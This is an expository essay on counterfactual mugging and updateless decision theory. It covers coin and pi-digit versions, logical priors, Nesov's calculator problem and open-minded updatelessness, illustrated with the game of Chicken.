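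Some agents have no probabilities from before the toss, which seem the obvious ones to use. Suppose an engineer builds an agent an hour after the coin lands tails and puts the result in its initial memory. This agent never gave heads a probability of one half. The engineer also knows the result, and would lose $100 and gain nothing by building an agent that pays. Yet the agent faces the same request, under the same rules, as one that watched the coin land.

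A defender of paying can answer that "before the toss" refers to a state of knowledge rather than a time. The agent should use the probabilities it would assign given everything it knows except the result. Nesov's original problem already requires this reading, because the agent never knew the rules without also knowing the result.

### How far back to go

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for following the policy one would have wanted to commit to, but he doesn't know which standpoint to judge it from. An agent could go back to last week, to its childhood, or to an imagined state before it knew anything, perhaps even basic logic. Earlier selves were also ignorant of more than how a coin would land. Many people grew up in a religion they now reject and wouldn't want those beliefs to govern what they do today. We could imagine a much wiser child, but then we have to decide what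 this child knows and what it has forgotten.

Carlsmith points out that the best policy can depend on whose probabilities are used. The hitchhiker should pay the driver if the policy is judged from the desert, but if it is judged from before the trip, it might be better to commit to refusing the lift, because someone who expected no rescue would not wander into deserts.

Often, though, it makes no difference how far back the agent goes. Suppose that before the toss it reads a report E about the coin, which it would have read however the coin was going to land. Judged from before the report, a policy of paying after reading E and seeing tails contributes

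P(E) × [10,000 × P(heads | E) − 100 × P(tails | E)]

to the agent's expected utility. P(E) is positive, so it can't change the sign, and the agent reaches the same decision whether or not it sets the report aside. It needs to set aside only what differs between the situations that the predictor links, which in counterfactual mugging is how the coin landed. This assumes that the earlier self would have interpreted the report in the same way. A child who believes that lucky charms control coins might not, and then the two standpoints really do disagree.

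It also assumes that the problem specifies which situations the predictor links. One LessWrong contributor imagined a game with a marble that is either red or blue. If it is red, the agent gains 1,000 units of utility, provided it would have given up 1,000 if the marble were blue. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, giving up the 1,000 is the better policy only if red has a weight above one half. The agent has studied the marble for years, and its probability for red has risen and fallen. At 0.6, the policy is worth 200, and at 0.3 it is worth −400. The agent then learns that the marble is blue.

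If the predictor asks what the agent would do with exactly the evidence it has collected, the agent can keep that evidence and use its last estimate before it learned the colour. But a red marble would probably have produced different evidence. If the predictor instead asks what the agent would do after whatever evidence a blue marble produces, the evidence also differs between the two situations, so the agent has to use its estimate from before it began its study.

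Demski proposes taking the standpoint of anyone who thinks about the problem in advance. Such a person doesn't know how future coins will land and can see that paying is the better policy. For Demski, the purpose of decision theory is to think ahead to guide later acts. Leong objects that paying does better "on average" only if the average includes the branch whose importance is in dispute. Demski's argument supports planning to pay in future games, but it doesn't obviously apply to a coin that landed before the agent had considered such a game.

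An earlier state of knowledge sometimes deserves priority. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), considers agents whose evidence deteriorates, so that it reveals less about their position in the world than it once did. He argues that they should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported. Otherwise their beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, and a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent's evidence has improved, so going back to believing that heads has a probability of one half would make its beliefs less accurate. An updateless agent that still gives heads a weight of one half when choosing its policy therefore can't justify that weight on grounds of accuracy.

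### A digit of pi instead of a coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's follow-up to his original post, replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic to create a problem called logical counterfactual mugging. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000, but only if the agent would pay when the digit is even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit might give each parity a probability of one half, which again makes the policy of paying worth $4,950.

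The coin could have landed heads, but the digit could not have been odd. It is therefore unclear what the predictor is supposed to forecast. Nesov explains his answer using the next digit, which is 5. Before paying the reward, the predictor must work out what the agent would do if this digit were even. Suppose the agent's program contains this line:

```
if is_odd(pi(n)): pay(100)
```

With n = 10,001, the program pays when it runs normally. The predictor replaces `is_odd(pi(n))` with `false` and runs the altered program, which doesn't pay, so the agent gets no reward. Nesov calls this replacement "surgery". It creates no contradiction, because the altered code is a different program.

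The surgery works because a single expression contains everything the agent knows about the digit. A commenter asked how the predictor could work out what an agent would do if 1 were even. So much of the agent's arithmetic depends on 1 being odd that there is no single expression to replace. Nesov thought the surgery would be hard but expected the idea to generalise. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer even for a digit of pi, because the forecast depends on how the predictor edits the program. An agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite its own code to make the forecast favourable.

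There is an objective answer if the predictor asks only what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit is even, because the predictor can run the agent's unaltered program with that false message as input. This fails if the agent checks the message. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the agent has enough computing power to check, and a commenter pointed out that it will find that the digit is odd. It is then unclear what the agent "would have done after verifying that the digit was even".

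One proposed repair has the predictor accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. From the false premise that the digit is even, one can prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses. But a proof that follows the agent's code may be short, while one that exploits the premise being false has to calculate the digit first. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose its reward merely because the digit's value turned out to have a short proof.

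### How much had the agent computed?

An agent that has seen a coin land can set aside what it saw and recover a probability of one half. This doesn't work for the digit's parity, because the axioms of arithmetic already imply it. By the ordinary rules of probability, an agent certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. The probability of one half describes an agent that hasn't finished the calculation, so the agent's probability "before I computed it" depends on how much it had computed by then.

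Suppose the agent runs a quick program that may contain a bug, and becomes 99% confident that the digit is even. The policy of paying is then worth 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 100 = $1. If another check raises its confidence to 99.5%, the policy is worth −$49.50. An agent that commits itself after the first check will therefore pay, while one that waits for the second will not, even though both started from the same axioms. A commenter observed that in an extreme case, such as a "coin" that depends on whether 1 equals 1, an agent would have known the answer before it could commit itself.

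*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for fixing the standpoint early. A program has to write a successor that will face the game with the millionth digit of pi. Only the successor can calculate the digit. The first program decides only whether its successor should pay, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If it gives each parity a probability of one half, it takes the bet and writes a successor that still pays after proving that the digit is even. To agree with the successors it would write, a program seems to need a permanent "logical prior", a set of initial weights on mathematical statements. It would then keep paying even when the parity was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

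One commenter distinguished the digit from the coin. Seeing tails tells an agent which of its possible worlds it is in, but doesn't change which worlds are possible. The digit is the same in every world, so learning it changes what the agent believes about all of them and gives it a reason to re-evaluate its policy. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay in the digit case. This distinction gives a principled reason to pay after a coin toss and refuse after a calculation. But if an agent that reasons this way writes its successor before learning the digit, it will still want the successor to pay.

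Such an agent can lower its expected gain by calculating the digit before it binds itself. Suppose it learns that the predictor will play the game tomorrow, and it can bind itself today. If it binds itself before calculating the digit, it expects to gain $4,950. If it calculates first, it won't bind itself when the digit is even. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing when the digit is odd, so the agent's expected gain falls to zero. Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility in ordinary decision problems, but it does here because the predictor responds to how the agent would use it.

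Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, sees this as a general trade-off. Learning the digit could help the agent elsewhere, for example if a quiz host asks for it, but it could also spoil a bargain that depends on the agent's ignorance. A commenter replied that a properly updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn the digit and still follow its earlier policy. The commenter is right once the agent has a policy for both cases. It can then give the quiz host the correct answer and still pay the predictor. Soto worries about how the agent chooses which facts to use for which purpose. If the choice depends on everything the agent has learned, it loses the benefit of its earlier ignorance, but if the choice depends only on its earlier knowledge, it must have foreseen each use.

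### What to write on the other answer sheet

Nesov devised another problem in which an agent is fairly sure of a mathematical fact but must decide whether to rely on it in a counterfactual situation. A test asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for the agent to work out by hand. The agent initially gives each parity a probability of one half. It has a calculator that is right 99% of the time and errs at random. The calculator shows "even", so the agent writes "even". The predictor then asks it to consider the situation where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. The agent must decide what the predictor will write on the answer sheet there, regardless of what its other self would write.

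One answer is that the agent should have "even" written in the other situation, because Q is the same number in both situations and the agent is 99% sure that it is even. If it is even, the calculator in the other situation made a mistake.

The other answer is "odd". Before the agent uses the calculator, the possibilities have these probabilities:

| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
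|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The agent's instruction affects only the right-hand column, where "odd" is correct with a weight of 0.495 and "even" with 0.005. A sheet is correct with probability 0.99 if each sheet has the answer that its own calculator shows, but with probability only 0.5 if both sheets have "even".

An agent that answers "even" holds fixed what it has learned about Q and changes only the display, while one that answers "odd" holds fixed the calculator's reliability and its own initial uncertainty, and lets Q differ with the display. If Q were a coin in a sealed box and the calculator were a scanner, we would have to ask whether the coin landed the same way in both situations. There seems to be no need to ask this about a formula, because its value can't vary, and this makes "even" the more natural answer.

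The updateless answer is more defensible than it first appears. The predictor acts on what the agent would say after seeing "even", and the agent would say the same thing whether Q is even or odd. The agent's instruction therefore can't convey any information about Q to the other sheet, whereas the calculator's display in that branch does convey some.

This depends on the predictor always consulting the agent that saw "even". Suppose instead that it consults the agent whatever the calculator shows, and writes the agent's instruction on the sheets where the calculator showed the opposite. If the agent always passes on its own calculator's answer, every sheet is correct whenever that calculator is right, which has probability 0.99. If each sheet is left with its own calculator's answer, each is also correct with probability 0.99, so the two policies tie.

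In a harder variant, the agent has a method that errs once in a trillion times, while its other self has an old calculator that errs once in ten. The agent's method shows that Q is even, and the old calculator shows "odd". If the predictor always consults the agent that saw "even", the updateless policy is still to write "odd", which is right nine times in ten by the initial probabilities. But the agent is now almost certain that this will put a wrong answer on the sheet. The same conflict between the initial probabilities and the agent's current beliefs arises after the coin lands tails, although describing how the coin might have landed doesn't require treating a mathematical falsehood as possible.

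### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

As Demski and Garrabrant pointed out, an earlier self may not have considered a possibility, in which case it has no probability to supply. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do when it thinks of something new after committing to a policy. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything important.

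A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its policy. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had thought of the possibility then. It switches to the policy that is best by those probabilities, among the policies consistent with its past actions. Unlike ordinary updating, this revises the agent's starting probabilities without treating its later observations as evidence.

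Their example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. The other driver moves first, but he perfectly predicts how Alice will respond and chooses what is best for him. She commits herself to daring whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. He dares anyway. Only then does it occur to her that some drivers are reckless and dare regardless of what they predict. Let c be the probability that she should have given to a reckless driver at the start:

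| Alice's policy | Ordinary driver | Reckless driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A closed-minded Alice dares, and crashes if the driver is reckless. An open-minded Alice swerves if c is above 1/10. For example, if she gives the two kinds of driver equal probabilities, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1.

But an ordinary driver can exploit her open mind. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised probabilities and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They consider a compromise in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would allow someone to exploit it, but Alice would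 then dare, which is worth −5 in the example. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, and that a person can regret a commitment without having been wrong to make it. The reply was that an open-minded agent gives up no expected value when judged from the start. That is true under the revised probabilities but not the original ones, under which daring was worth 0. Alice therefore needs a good reason to trust the revision. One popular rule for revising probabilities after thinking of a new possibility keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and critics have pointed out that a new possibility can also affect the relative probabilities of the old ones.

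Demski begins *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a case in which the agent pays the predictor after tails. A week later, the predictor returns with the same request and explains that it is using the same coin toss. The agent's fixed prior still assigns one half each to heads and tails, so the calculation again favours paying. The agent could pay every week, losing $5,200 a year, and never see a different result. With a fresh toss each week, it would receive $10,000 in about half the weeks.

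In the discussion of the post, Demski connects revisable updatelessness with long-run frequencies. Paying is most compelling when the predictor has a long record of offering similar choices and when the digit of pi is far into its expansion. This would explain why the repeated single toss seems unattractive. But Nesov's original request also involves a single toss, so an agent that relies on frequencies has to decide which other tosses belong in the same series.

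In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original proposers says an agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility or when it reflects on the principles by which it sets priors. The second ground could justify almost any revision. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even might conclude that it should never have given a mathematical impossibility a probability of one half, and so refuse to pay. It has no similar reason to revise its probability for a fair coin. Whether an open-minded agent pays in logical counterfactual mugging therefore depends on whether the prior it "should have had" includes perfect arithmetic. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to future work.

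Soto thinks that open-mindedness helps agents find safer commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and keeping a bargain. He acknowledges that others disagree. Agents can update on some kinds of information and not others, but he doubts that any simple rule will tell them which to update on. They also have to decide how long to think before committing. In Chicken, each driver wants to commit to daring before learning what the other will do. If both do, they crash, though either might have swerved after a little more thought.
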